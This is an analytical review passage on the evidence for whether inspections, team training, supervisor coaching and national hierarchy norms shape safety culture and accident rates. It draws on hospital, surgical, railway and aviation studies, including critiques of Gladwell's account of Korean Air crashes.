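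Independence therefore requires someone other than the client to choose the auditor, pay the fee and check the auditor's work. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired its own auditor. They suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where an auditor needs a long time to understand a client, as in finance.

An auditor's pollution readings are much easier to check than findings about safety culture, because an engineer can measure the same chimney again. A second team could repeat confidential interviews with a company's junior staff, but people may answer differently on another day or to another interviewer, so a disagreement would not prove that the first team had been too lenient. Records of competence are easier to check than interviews because other instructors can re-examine the same pilot, as happened with the Crossair commander.

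### Vigilance while inspectors are present

Safer behaviour may also last only as long as the visit. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, sends inspectors unannounced every 18 to 36 months to observe the hospital at work for a week. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) compared outcomes for patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during inspection weeks with outcomes for those admitted in the three weeks before or after. The patients were covered by Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older Americans.

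Of the patients admitted during inspections, 7.03 per cent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 per cent of the others. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, or about one death fewer for every 800 admissions. In major teaching hospitals it was 0.38 points, or about one in 260. The overall gap is only slightly larger than its margin of error. But when the researchers randomly shuffled the inspection dates 1,000 times, the real gap was larger than 99.5 per cent of the resulting gaps.

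Jena, who is also a physician, calls the inspectors' arrival "an enormous fire drill for hospitals" in Medical Xpress' *Hospital patients less likely to die when accreditation surveys* (2017). He had thought the distraction might harm patients. The researchers do not know what staff did differently, but Jena suggests that sharper attention and fewer interruptions may matter. The change went beyond paperwork, since tidier records cannot keep a patient alive for 30 days.

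However, mortality returned to its usual level outside the inspection week. If staff had come to regard the extra care as normal, deaths should have stayed lower after the inspectors left. Barnett, in Harvard Medical School's *Under Scrutiny*, compares the effect to traffic slowing when drivers see a police officer ahead. The result is good evidence that inspections change practice temporarily, but no evidence that they change assumptions. It also suggests that hospitals could save more lives with the staff and equipment they already have.

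The design would miss any benefit that comes from hospitals being more careful all year because inspectors might come in any week. Their death rates would be the same before, during and after a visit, so comparing those periods would show no effect. To measure this benefit, researchers would have to compare hospitals that expect surprise visits with hospitals that do not.

*The effect of external inspections on safety in acute hospitals* (Castro-Avila, Bloor and Thompson, 2019) found that neither of two inspection regimes in England produced a meaningful improvement in rates of pressure ulcers or harmful falls. The study followed 150 hospital trusts, the organisations that run public hospitals. Over a year, the national regulator inspected 66 trusts under a new regime with larger teams and longer visits, and 46 under its old one, leaving 38 uninspected. Both kinds of harm were already becoming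 less common. The decline in falls slowed after the inspections, but it also slowed in the uninspected trusts, so the inspections probably did not cause the slowdown.

This evidence is weaker than it would be if the regulator had chosen trusts at random. Of the trusts under the new regime, 27 per cent were in "special measures" for poor performance, compared with 3 per cent of the uninspected trusts. The trusts also collected the data themselves, on a single day each month, so the data could easily have missed extra care taken only during the visit. The English and American findings are compatible if inspections mostly produce short periods of vigilance.

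### Higher scores and unchanged care

A trial in Tanzania came closest to measuring what staff do separately from what their organisation can show an inspector. *Effect of a multifaceted intervention to improve clinical quality of care* (King, Powell-Jackson and colleagues, 2021) reports on SafeCare, a programme that certifies clinics and hospitals at five levels. Assessors scored 237 private and church-run facilities against 170 standards. Half, chosen at random, then received an improvement plan, mentoring visits, training and the chance to apply for loans. The others received only a report of their scores.

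At least 18 months later, the supported facilities scored 4.4 points higher on a scale of 100. The researchers then measured care in two ways the facilities did not know about in advance. Fieldworkers watched more than 5,000 consultations and procedures, and saw staff take the right precautions against infection 57 per cent of the time in supported facilities and 55 per cent in the others. Healthy fieldworkers also posed as patients with conditions such as asthma or tuberculosis. Staff treated 27 per cent of them correctly in the supported facilities and 29 per cent in the others. Neither difference was distinguishable from chance.

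The facilities met more of the standards, but this did little for patients in the consulting room. Such a gap between means and ends, which Bromley and Powell describe, can arise without anyone cheating. King and colleagues suggest that the support may have been too light, that the standards may have had too little connection with clinical work, and that facilities lacked money and incentives to improve. Both groups had an initial assessment, so the trial tests the support that followed, not the assessment.

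Research on hospital accreditation looks more favourable if one counts the studies. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a 2021 review, lists 15 studies that found better patient outcomes and five that found no effect. But several of the favourable studies compare hospitals that comply well with hospitals that comply badly, and a well-run hospital is likely both to satisfy assessors and to have better patient outcomes. *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases*, a South Korean study, found that fewer heart attack and stroke patients died after hospitals gained accreditation, but treatment may have been improving anyway. *A systematic review of hospital accreditation* (2015) reports that an earlier review, which required stronger study designs, found only two suitable studies of external inspection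 and drew no firm conclusion.

### Silent juniors and rare disasters

These researchers all measured injuries, pollution, deaths or the quality of care, not what staff took for granted. If a nurse notices a surgeon's mistake and says nothing, the hospital's death rate is affected only if the patient dies as a result, and even then nobody can identify that death from the total. Researchers observe such behaviour more directly in trials that train staff to speak up.

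Hospital researchers have started to look at safety culture directly. Australia made short-notice assessments compulsory for its hospitals after a trial in 2017, and *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety* (2026) sets out a plan to study their effect on safety culture. According to the paper, a Danish trial found unannounced visits no better than announced ones at detecting problems, but that trial did not examine culture.

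No lottery of practical size could measure the effect of inspections on rare disasters. Suppose that inspections reduced disasters by 9.4 per cent, as they did injuries in California. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this at the usual level of significance, researchers would need about 1,700 disasters in the uninspected group. If each plant averaged one disaster every 1,000 years, they would have to observe 1.7 million plant-years in each group. Even if inspections halved the risk, they would need nearly 50 disasters among the uninspected plants, or almost 50,000 plant-years in each group.

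Researchers also can't safely use injuries as a substitute for measuring safety culture, since injuries can fall while other accidents become more common, as happened on the Norwegian passenger ships. An inspector who gets a company to guard its machines and mop its floors may prevent many injuries without making junior staff more willing to stop a dangerous operation.

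## Controlled studies of training people to speak up and lead safely

Training is the most direct way for a regulator or customer to get junior staff to speak up. A training standard can require a company to teach juniors how to object, and to teach captains, surgeons and supervisors how to respond. Researchers have evaluated many such courses, but few studies compared the trained staff with a similar untrained group, and even fewer assigned the groups at random.

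### What crew resource management teaches

CRM courses cover leadership, teamwork, sharing the workload, keeping track of the situation, avoiding distractions and handling stress. *Simulation-based education for building clinical teams* describes the usual format. An instructor explains the ideal behaviour in a lecture or small group, and the team practises it in a realistic simulated emergency. A facilitator then reviews the performance with the team, often using video. According to *Learning from safety incidents in high-reliability organizations*, a New Zealand study found that having pilots and flight attendants work through emergencies together was particularly useful because it broke down barriers to communication.

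Many courses also teach juniors to object in graded steps, so that they do not have to choose between saying nothing and defying the captain. One common version is called PACE, for probe, alert, challenge and emergency. If a captain has gone below the minimum altitude without seeing the runway, the copilot might proceed like this:

1. **Probe:** ask a question that draws attention to the problem, such as "Can you see the runway?"
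2. **Alert:** state the danger, such as "We're below minimum and I can't see any lights."
3. **Challenge:** object to the plan and say what has to happen, such as "Captain, this isn't safe, we have to go around."
4. **Emergency:** warn of immediate danger and, if the captain still does not respond, take control.

The Crossair copilot did not reach even the first step, because "Two four" gave the altitude without questioning the descent. The first officer at Lubbock asked about abandoning the landing but stopped after being refused. Someone who has practised the sequence can treat a refusal as the cue for the next step. A captain who has taken the same course should also recognise a challenge as part of the procedure, not an insult. But the steps don't help a copilot who has not noticed the error, and both Crossair pilots had taken CRM courses.

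### From enjoying the course to preventing accidents

Reviewers usually sort evaluations of crew resource management (CRM) training into four levels, using the training researcher Donald Kirkpatrick's scheme. The levels cover whether trainees liked the course, whether it changed their knowledge or attitudes, whether they behaved differently afterwards, and whether the organisation became safer.

*Team training in the skies* (Salas, Burke and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 58 evaluations of crew resource management (CRM) training in aviation. Trainees generally liked the courses, learned from them and changed their behaviour in the desired direction. *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006) reviewed 28 evaluations from aviation, medicine, shipping, nuclear power and offshore oil. Trainees still liked the courses, but the results for learning and behaviour were mixed, both within and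 between industries. Neither review could determine whether CRM training had made any organisation safer. In 2008, O'Connor and colleagues pooled 16 evaluations and found large average effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium one on knowledge. This does not contradict the mixed results of 2006, because an average can be large even if some courses achieve little.

There is less evidence at the higher levels because behaviour and accidents are much harder to measure than enjoyment, which needs only a questionnaire after the training. Research on accidents also needs untrained crews for comparison, and hardly any are left once a regulator has made the training compulsory. Histories of reform cannot isolate the effect of training, because Korean Air adopted CRM alongside many other changes, and US nuclear plants introduced accredited training in the same way.

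Hospital research has similar weaknesses. In *Effectiveness of classroom based crew resource management training*, Kemper, de Bruijne and colleagues (2011) attributed the inconclusive findings on behaviour to weak study designs and a shortage of direct observation. In *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of crew resource management training*, O'Dea, O'Connor and Keogh (2014) still called for more robust designs, with more hospitals and longer follow-up. Some studies do ask about speaking up. In one, summarised in *Interventions to improve team effectiveness within health care*, staff of a children's cardiac unit said after simulator training that they were more likely to tell the leader of a resuscitation team about a mistake in treatment. The reviewers graded this evidence C, near the bottom of their scale. Staff's expectations may not reliably predict how they will act in front of a superior.

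A 2020 review by O'Donovan and McAuliffe, described in Beckel and colleagues' survey for the FAA, covered 14 studies of attempts to get health-care teams to speak up or feel safe doing so. Courses alone often failed to change behaviour. Programmes in which leaders took part looked more promising, and staff became more willing to speak up after watching videos in which senior colleagues encouraged it.

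Beckel and colleagues also describe a one-day workshop at a nuclear processing plant, which employees of every rank attended with their immediate colleagues. It changed safety attitudes only among managers and better-paid staff. The researchers suspected that the others felt no ownership of the workshop because management had started it and appointed the trainers. If so, a training standard may have least effect on the junior staff it is meant to help, because the regulator imposes the course on management and management imposes it on them.

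### Two compulsory programmes in surgery

Hospitals are the best place to study how compulsory training affects outcomes, because deaths after surgery are common enough for researchers to count. In 2009 a study of eight hospitals around the world reported that deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent of surgical patients after the hospitals adopted a 19-item checklist from the World Health Organization (WHO). Teams using the checklist pause before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Team members introduce themselves, confirm the patient's identity and discuss matters such as expected blood loss. Within two years, health authorities in many places were promoting or requiring checklists.

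Neily, Mills and colleagues (2010), in *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality*, evaluated a programme at the Veterans Health Administration, which runs public hospitals for US military veterans. In October 2006 a senior official ordered every hospital with a surgical department and an intensive care unit to take part. Each hospital closed its operating rooms for a day so that surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and technicians could train together. They learned CRM methods, including how to challenge each other over safety risks, and had to hold briefings before operations and debriefings afterwards.

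From July 2010, the health ministry in the Canadian province of Ontario required hospitals to report publicly how often their surgical teams used a safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared deaths and complications before and after each hospital adopted a checklist.

| | US veterans' hospitals | Ontario |
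| --- | --- | --- |
| What hospitals had to do | Train whole teams, then hold briefings and debriefings guided by a checklist | Report how often staff used a checklist |
| Support | Two months of preparation, a day's course and a year of quarterly coaching calls | Optional materials, with no formal team training required |
| Hospitals compared | 74 trained, 34 not yet trained | 101, before and after adoption |
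| Period | The year of training against the year before | Three months before against three months after, leaving out the months around adoption |
| Evidence that staff used the checklist | Interviews with hospital staff | Hospitals' own figures, 98 per cent or more after June 2010 |
| Deaths per 1,000 operations | From 17 to 14 in trained hospitals, from 15 to 14 in the others | From 7.1 to 6.5 |

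In the veterans' hospitals, deaths fell by 18 per cent where staff were trained and by 7 per cent where they were not. Deaths fell by a further 0.5 per 1,000 operations for each additional quarter in the programme, and fell more where staff reported holding more briefings. This is what one would expect if the programme worked.

However, the order of training was not random. Regional directors ranked the available dates by how ready their hospitals were, so the hospitals trained early may have been the most likely to improve anyway. The trained hospitals also began with two more deaths per 1,000 operations than the others, and their rate then fell by two per 1,000 more. A good programme could have closed this gap, but death rates also tend to return to normal after a bad year. Neily and colleagues therefore compared hospitals with similar starting rates, and still found a decline about 50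 per cent larger in the trained ones. This comparison could not account for unrecorded differences, such as a head of surgery who was already keen on teamwork.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from people challenging their superiors. Teams told the researchers that briefings had revealed patients on blood-thinning drugs, patients who still needed clearance from a heart specialist, and missing implants. A nurse can point out a missing implant without contradicting anyone. At their final interview, 47 per cent of the trained hospitals reported better communication among operating-room staff, but nobody measured how often junior staff objected to a surgeon's decision.

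In Ontario, the small fall in deaths could easily have been due to chance, and complications hardly changed, going from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent. No individual hospital had a statistically significant change in deaths.

One explanation is that many teams were not actually using the checklist. The surgeon Atul Gawande, whose research group helped develop it, compared the study to a drug trial in which nobody knows whether the patients took the drug. British hospitals had also reported almost universal adoption after a national mandate, but observers found teams following the critical elements in only 9 per cent of cases. At a Dutch hospital where the checklist was mandatory, staff completed it fully in 39 per cent of operations. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* reports similar doubts about Ontario from Lucian Leape, a patient-safety specialist at Harvard. In Ontario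 a coordinator, often a nurse in the operating room, decided whether the team had completed the checklist, and the hospital's published figure was based on those decisions. This arrangement makes decoupling likely, but no one observed enough operations in Ontario to confirm it.

Gawande also blamed the lack of team training and the short follow-up. But 97 of the 101 hospitals told Urbach and colleagues that they had used some kind of special intervention or educational programme. These were not standardised, and may have ranged from serious practice to a short talk. On follow-up, Gawande pointed out that deaths in the veterans' hospitals took three months to start falling and then kept falling for a year. Urbach and colleagues had tried longer and shorter periods, with similar results.

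Another possibility is that the checklist itself has little effect. Urbach and colleagues wrote in a reply to their critics, *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), that few people had considered this. Many items on the list, such as marking the surgical site, were already standard in North America, and earlier research suggested that even perfect care would prevent far fewer than half of surgical deaths. Simple before-and-after studies can also overstate a checklist's benefits. Staff tend to skip it in emergencies, when patients are most likely to die, so a study that counts only operations with a completed checklist leaves out many of the deaths.

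The two sides also disagreed about whether the Ontario study was large enough. Gawande thought it too small to detect a benefit, partly because it included many low-risk procedures. About 61 per cent of the operations were day cases, and a fifth were on the eye. Urbach and colleagues had argued in the original study that more than 200,000 operations were enough to detect the large effects reported elsewhere. Allowing for chance, the Ontario figures are compatible with anything from a 20 per cent reduction in the odds of death to a 3 per cent increase. They rule out the near-halving in the WHO study, so Urbach is right about large effects, but Gawande is right that the study could have missed a smaller benefit, such as the 18 per cent fall in the veterans' hospitals. After subtracting the 7 per cent fall that occurred without training, the veterans' programme reduced deaths by only about 12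 per cent (0.82 ÷ 0.93 ≈ 0.88), which is well within the Ontario range.

The studies therefore conflict much less than their conclusions suggest. They do not prove that team training succeeds where a bare mandate fails, although that is a reasonable guess. The Veterans Health Administration could have settled the question with little extra effort by training its hospitals in random order. Training them all took two years, so some had to wait anyway, and those still waiting would have formed a fair comparison group. Urbach and colleagues recommend this kind of trial, known as a stepped wedge, for measures that a whole hospital has to adopt together.

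### Changing what supervisors do

Other researchers have focused on the people in charge. If Schein is right that employees learn what matters by watching their leaders, changing a supervisor's daily habits should achieve more than telling workers to be careful.

The clearest example in the review by Beckel and colleagues is Zohar's 2002 experiment at an equipment maintenance company. Every week for eight weeks, the researchers told supervisors what percentage of their conversations with workers were about safety. The supervisors' own managers kept telling them that safety was a high priority. The share of conversations about safety rose from 9 to 58 per cent, and workers' use of earplugs rose from 25 to 73 per cent. Both were still at the higher level five months after the programme. Injuries fell and survey scores for safety climate improved in these supervisors' groups, while in the comparison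 groups injuries rose and the scores did not improve.

Assignment to groups was not fully random, but the result is impressive because the study followed the effect from supervisors' behaviour through to injuries. The result also fits both theories of culture. Hopkins could point out that attitudes improved along with a new habit, and Schein could point out that workers responded to what their leaders paid attention to. The study does not show whether the habits would last under a new manager with other priorities.

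Kines and colleagues got similar results in 2010 by coaching construction foremen to bring safety into everyday conversations and giving them feedback every two weeks. Safety came up more often, physical conditions on the sites improved, and the foremen talked no less about production. In a metal fabrication plant, Zohar and Polachek (2014) gave supervisors only two feedback sessions, six weeks apart, on how workers saw the supervisors' priorities. Safety consultants from outside the company then gave the supervisors' groups better audit scores. An audit can evidently detect a real improvement, though here the feedback produced it.

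Short courses have weaker results. Schwatka and colleagues (2019) tested a 2.5-hour course on safety leadership among supervisors at 20 construction companies. The course taught them to set an example, involve their teams, listen, coach and give recognition. Trained supervisors knew more about these skills and said they intended to use them, but the researchers found no change among workers. They did not observe the supervisors on site, so they could not tell whether the supervisors failed to act on their intentions or acted on them without effect.

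A standard that required only attendance at such a course would risk the gap between means and ends that Bromley and Powell describe. The contrast with Zohar's study suggests that a standard should require repeated measurement of what supervisors do. The comparison is not a direct test, however, because the two studies took place in different industries and Zohar's supervisors were also under continued pressure from their managers.

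Leadership training may not need to mention safety to improve the safety climate. In a 2009 study by Mullen and Kelloway, some health-care managers attended a half-day workshop on safety leadership, others attended one on general leadership, and a third group had no training. Employees whose managers took the safety workshop rated the safety climate higher than employees of untrained managers did, but not significantly higher than employees whose managers took the general workshop.

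Training can also backfire. Pousette and Törner (2016) studied six Swedish construction sites, three of which received four hours of instruction in holding meetings to prepare the day's work. Safety climate got worse at these three sites and better at the others. The researchers suggest that workers saw the meetings as an attempt to increase efficiency. Two of the three trained sites had also recently had layoffs and changes of management, which could explain the decline on their own.

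### The railway programme

The closest thing to a successful safety culture programme backed by a regulator is Clear Signal for Action, a pilot in a transportation department of the Union Pacific Railroad. The Federal Railroad Administration sponsored it, and Zuschlag and colleagues evaluated it in 2016. The US railway industry had a strict chain of command and tended to punish people for accidents. Under the programme, workers took turns observing each other with a checklist of safe and risky behaviour, and discussed what they saw without blame. Workers and managers then looked for the underlying causes and fixed them together, and managers learned to promote safety without relying on discipline.

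Over several years, risky behaviour fell by 80 per cent, and derailments and other incidents by 81 per cent. Surveys showed that workers and managers trusted each other more. These are among the largest effects in the review, but they probably overstate what the programme achieved. The figures for risky behaviour came from workers observing each other, and workers may become more lenient as they get to know their colleagues' habits. The programme also began after a series of high-profile accidents, when some improvement was likely anyway.

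The regulator sponsored the pilot but did not impose it. Local managers, workers and unions had to be willing to work together, and the two full-time facilitators came from the union. The result shows what a regulator can achieve with a willing company, but it is weak evidence about the effect of ordering an unwilling company to change, which is the more common reason for regulation.

A similar programme at an Amtrak site failed. Its organisers had deliberately kept supervisors and managers off the steering committee, and employees were unsure who was in charge or whom to tell about safety problems. Committee members took little part, and the programme had no measurable goals. An auditor who checked only for a steering committee and a method of observation would have passed both railways.

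Leaders' commitment also made the difference in a 2006 study of two industrial plants by Nielsen and colleagues. Both plants began requiring employees to report near misses and minor incidents as well as serious injuries. Only the plant with strongly committed leaders improved, with more reports of minor events and fewer injuries that kept people off work. Two plants are too few to prove that leaders' commitment matters, but the finding agrees with the Amtrak failure and with the studies of speaking up in hospitals.

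### The traits without a tested remedy

These programmes mostly encouraged supervisors to talk to workers about safety, or workers to watch each other. Neither requires a junior to tell a superior that a decision is wrong. Beckel and colleagues list only one kind of intervention for the trait of raising concerns, the video messages from senior leaders. They found none for a questioning attitude or for decision-making, the traits that hierarchy is likely to affect most.

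Part of this gap exists because the review included only studies that explicitly described themselves as research on safety culture, which left out much of the work on CRM. The veterans' programme, for example, taught staff to challenge each other but does not appear in the review. Yet adding the CRM studies does not close the gap, because few of them observed whether trained juniors challenged a senior's mistake.

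Counting error reports cannot replace observing staff, because an inspector cannot tell from a rise in reports whether staff have become more careless or more honest. Beckel and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Leroy and colleagues in which nursing teams that felt safe speaking up reported more treatment errors, unless they also gave safety a high priority, in which case they reported far fewer.

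Simulators allow a better test because an actor playing the senior can make a planned mistake, and researchers can record whether the junior notices it, objects, and persists after a refusal. If researchers assign juniors to training at random and repeat the exercise a year later, they can measure the training's effect and how long it lasts. The weakness is that contradicting an actor carries no risk to a junior's career.

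## Surveys and cross-country statistics on hierarchy and safety

If national norms of deference determine the safety culture of a country's airlines and power plants, audits and courses on speaking up will achieve least where people need them most, but good ones could still work if the norms only make speaking up harder. Researchers have used employee surveys, cockpit recordings and accident statistics from dozens of countries to investigate which is true. These data can show whether hierarchy and accidents tend to occur together, but the effect of hierarchy is hard to isolate because countries with different norms also differ in wealth, airports and courts.

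### How deferential pilots are

Most of this research relies on the power distance scores of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch psychologist who surveyed IBM employees in the 1960s and 1970s. One of his questions was how often, in their experience, employees were afraid to disagree with their managers. Hofstede combined the answers to such questions into one score per country. *Culture and Plane Crashes* (Enomoto and Geisler, 2017) lists the scores of 68 countries, which range from 11 for Austria to 104 for Malaysia. The United States scores 40 and South Korea 60.

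Hofstede's scores are crude. They come from IBM's office staff, who may not resemble a country's pilots. He also had only one score for Arab countries, so Enomoto and Geisler used 80 for 11 countries from Mauritania to Qatar. GLOBE, another international project, covered 62 countries. But according to OSHwiki, an online encyclopaedia of workplace safety, its questionnaire went to 17,000 middle managers, who can't report how hierarchy looks to the most junior staff.

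The psychologists Robert Helmreich and Ashleigh Merritt measured power distance among pilots themselves and ranked 19 countries by the results. In *The Ethnic Theory of Plane Crashes*, a chapter of *Outliers* (2008), the journalist Malcolm Gladwell gives the top and bottom of their ranking and claims that it matches the ranking of countries by plane crashes "very closely". The accident rates that Enomoto and Geisler compiled allow a rough check of this claim.

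| Country | Pilots' rank for power distance | Hofstede's national score | Accidents per million flights, 1970–2012 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brazil | 1 | 69 | 12.2 |
| South Korea | 2 | 60 | 2.6 |
| Morocco | 3 | 70 | 11.0 |
| Mexico | 4 | 81 | 15.7 |
| Philippines | 5 | 94 | 27.0 |
| United States | 15 | 40 | 4.5 |
| Ireland | 16 | 28 | 2.0 |
| South Africa | 17 | 49 | 11.2 |
| Australia | 18 | 36 | 3.9 |
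| New Zealand | 19 | 22 | 3.9 |

South Korea and South Africa do not fit the pattern. South Korea's figure needs some caution, because a bad decade at one airline may not show up in a 43-year average. Enomoto and Geisler also do not say whether they count a crash abroad against the airline's home country or the country where it happened.

Pilots also differ from their compatriots. South Korea's pilots are the second most deferential, but its national score is the lowest of the five countries with the most deferential pilots. South African pilots are less deferential than American ones, although South Africa has the higher national score. Recruitment from the air force or an airline's own habits might explain these differences, and an airline can change both.

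Helmreich and Merritt's ranking is based on attitudes and does not show how often copilots challenge captains. The linguists Ute Fischer and Judith Orasanu came closer to measuring this by asking captains and first officers what they would say to get the other pilot to avoid a storm 25 miles ahead. According to Gladwell, captains overwhelmingly chose a command, such as "Turn thirty degrees right", while first officers overwhelmingly chose a hint, such as saying that the weather on the radar looked mean.

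Hinting is common in low-scoring countries too. Before the Air Florida crash in Washington in 1982, the American first officer hinted three times that there was ice on the wings. Switzerland's score of 34 is lower than the United States', yet the Crossair copilot stayed silent near Zurich.

### Gladwell's argument and its critics

Gladwell argues that deference explains why Korean Air lost aircraft about 17 times as often per departure as United Airlines between 1988 and 1998. His main evidence is the cockpit recording from a Korean Air flight that hit a hill near Guam in 1997. The captain planned to land by sight, at night and with storms nearby, and had prepared no alternative. The first officer asked, "Don't you think it rains more? In this area, here?" Later the flight engineer remarked that the weather radar had helped a lot. Gladwell takes both remarks as warnings from men who did not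 dare criticise a superior openly. He argues that in Korean conversation the listener must work out what a speaker means, and that this captain was too tired to do so. The first officer and flight engineer both called for a go-around before the captain did, but only seconds before the crash.

This reading depends on guesswork, because a transcript does not show what a speaker meant or held back. The first officer may have been warning the captain, or he may have been talking about the rain. Gladwell also describes a tired crew, bad weather and a landing aid that was out of service, and any of these could have contributed to the crash even if deference played no part.

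Gladwell's other main case fits the theory less well. In 1990 a jet of the Colombian airline Avianca ran out of fuel near New York. The captain twice told the first officer to declare an emergency, but the first officer told controllers only that the plane was running out of fuel, at the end of routine replies. If he had deferred to his captain, he would have declared the emergency. Gladwell argues that he was deferring to New York's brusque controllers. That is possible, but a theory that can explain both obeying and disobeying the captain is hard to refute. Gladwell also puts Colombia at the opposite end of the power distance scale from the United States, although Colombia's score of 67 is one point below France's.

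MPR News' *Why do airplanes crash?* (2008) objects that English is the mandatory aviation language on international flights, which would limit the influence of Korean forms of address. This is only a partial answer, since two Korean pilots can still speak Korean to each other. But it suggests another explanation, that some crews may have struggled with English.

MPR News also points out that one of the lost Korean jets was shot down, but Gladwell's list of seven earlier losses includes two that Soviet fighters shot down, in 1978 and 1983, and one that a bomb destroyed in 1987. Removing these three makes the list less impressive but does not affect the comparison with United, because that comparison starts in 1988.

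Greenspun (2009), in *Foreign Airline Safety versus U.S. Major Airlines*, offers the rival explanation that first officers at foreign airlines have hardly any experience commanding an aircraft. Such a copilot may stay silent because he doubts his own judgement, whatever his nationality. If Greenspun is right, a training standard should require time in command as well as lessons in assertiveness.

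Some critics accept that hierarchy plays a role. The "Ask the Pilot" column in Salon (2008) accepts that friction between captains and first officers contributed to several accidents, and that South Korea had a well-publicised problem with it in the 1990s. The dispute is over whether national culture or the airline caused the problem. People still turn quickly to the cultural explanation. After an Asiana jet crashed in 2013, National Geographic (2013) reported that some observers were asking about a link to Korean culture while officials were still investigating pilot error.

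### What crews said before 172 accidents

A large set of recordings is better evidence than a few chosen ones. In *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021) analysed transcripts from 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018 involving airlines from 42 countries. Research assistants marked every remark in which a crew member raised a hazard, and noted how the others responded.

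Someone in the crew raised a hazard in all but two of the accidents, and one of those two was a bombing. Often the warning came too late or the others ignored it. On one cargo flight, the flight engineer warned twice about low airspeed while the captain was looking for a light near the runway, and the aircraft stalled. The count includes warnings by captains, and a single remark anywhere in the transcript was enough for a crew to qualify.

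A 50-point rise in the power distance score of an airline's home country reduced by about a third the odds that a junior's remark raised a hazard. Captains from high-scoring countries raised hazards more often than other captains, and there was no clear sign that they listened less. Hierarchy apparently had more effect on who spoke up than on how people reacted.

Captains also listened better after CRM courses began around 1981, but only at airlines from countries with low power distance. A training standard developed for American crews may therefore lose much of its effect when a regulator copies it elsewhere. However, the evidence is only a comparison over time, and airlines adopted the courses in different years.

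Crews raised fewer hazards after 1981. Noort, Reader and Gillespie suggest that captains may have responded to the first warning, so that nobody had to repeat it, or that successful warnings prevented crashes. The second possibility is a problem for the whole study because the data exclude flights on which a junior's objection saved the aircraft, so the transcripts cannot show how often speaking up works. The researchers also did not know the pilots' nationalities and used the airline's home country instead.

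### Power distance and accident rates

Boeing reported in 1993 that countries with high power distance had more airline accidents, and a study of 14 NATO air forces later found the same for military flying. Neither study controlled for national wealth or weather. Enomoto and Geisler controlled for both, and for the number of flights, in comparing 68 countries from 1970 to 2012. They used income per head as a stand-in for the quality of airports, maintenance and pilot education.

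Countries with higher power distance still had more accidents. A score ten points higher went with about five more accidents over the 43 years, a result that chance alone would produce less than one time in 20. The effect was small. On a common scale, Enomoto and Geisler put it at 0.06, compared with 0.98 for the number of flights and −0.07 for income.

Even this small effect is doubtful. Across the countries with data, income per head had a correlation of only 0.14 with investment in airports and 0.05 with spending on their maintenance, where 1 would be a perfect match. Income is therefore a poor stand-in for either, and some of the apparent effect of hierarchy may come from bad runways and weak air traffic control.

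The equation also adds the same number of accidents for each point of power distance whether a country has one million flights or 300 million. For South Korea, it predicts about 58 accidents, but the country had 15. Finally, the accident counts include corporate jets and military transports, while the flight counts include only airlines.

In the raw figures, a country's power distance score does little to determine its accident rate. Among the 11 Arab countries that share a score of 80, accident rates range from under three per million flights in Qatar to 135 in Sudan. Malaysia has the highest score of all but a lower accident rate than the United States.

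Rich countries differ widely on Hofstede's scale, from Austria at 11 to France at 68, but they may hardly differ in airline safety. Arnold Barnett (2019), who is not the Barnett of the hospital inspections, compared airline passengers' risk of death in long-established rich countries from 2008 to 2017. These countries differed less than one would expect from chance alone. Fatal crashes there are so rare that real differences could easily go unnoticed, but large differences are unlikely.

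### Regulation, boards and chief executives

Khadivar, Fardnia and Walker (2025), in *Flying safe*, looked at an airline's leaders and its country's institutions instead of power distance. They used data on 372 airlines in 70 countries from 1990 to 2016 and compared each year's accidents with the airline's circumstances the year before.

Airlines had fewer accidents when their directors had more professional and academic qualifications and sat on fewer other boards. Airlines whose chief executive had been in the job longer also had fewer accidents, but this link weakened once the researchers included the other factors, and it could then be due to chance. All these findings rest on fewer than 100 cases in which an airline had an accident during the year and the researchers had data on its board. The finding on qualifications also depends heavily on how the researchers allowed for other differences,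 because before any adjustment, directors' average number of qualifications was almost the same in years with accidents (1.94) as in years without (1.95).

Countries with stronger legal institutions also had safer airlines. Each extra point on a ten-point scale for the efficiency of the courts was associated with 17 to 33 per cent fewer accidents, depending on the other variables in the model. For the rule of law, the figure was 11 to 14 per cent. Beckel and colleagues cite the study as evidence that airlines are safer under stricter regulation, and conclude from this and other research that regulators are pivotal in shaping safety culture.

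Khadivar and colleagues used legal scores that credit-risk agencies had compiled to assess countries' institutions in general. The scores do not measure aviation regulation, such as how often inspectors visited an airline or what they demanded. The researchers did not measure safety culture either.

A direct measure of aviation rules would not show whether regulation changes safety culture either. Countries with good courts are usually rich enough to afford good radar, and their airlines can afford newer aircraft. Strict regulators may prevent crashes by grounding airlines that neglect maintenance, without making copilots readier to object. Safety culture may also affect regulation, because airlines that already take safety seriously have less reason to lobby against strict rules. To link regulation to culture, researchers would have to observe and survey crews before and after some countries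 tightened their rules, and compare them with crews in countries that did not.

### Safety culture in European air traffic control

Surveys of safety culture itself avoid some of these problems. Noort, Reader, Shorrock and Kirwan (2016), in *The relationship between national culture and safety culture*, used answers from 13,616 air traffic management employees in 21 European countries. All of them worked in the same industry, so differences between industries cannot explain the results.

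Safety culture scores were lower in countries with high uncertainty avoidance, Hofstede's measure of how uncomfortable people are with ambiguity and how much they rely on rules. The researchers suggest that these norms make staff more anxious about risk, more dependent on protocols, more worried about reporting incidents and less open to other views. *Safety sans Frontières*, an earlier study by the same team (Reader, Noort and colleagues), also linked the scores to power distance. Reader and colleagues found that safety culture was most positive in Northern Europe and least positive in Southern Europe.

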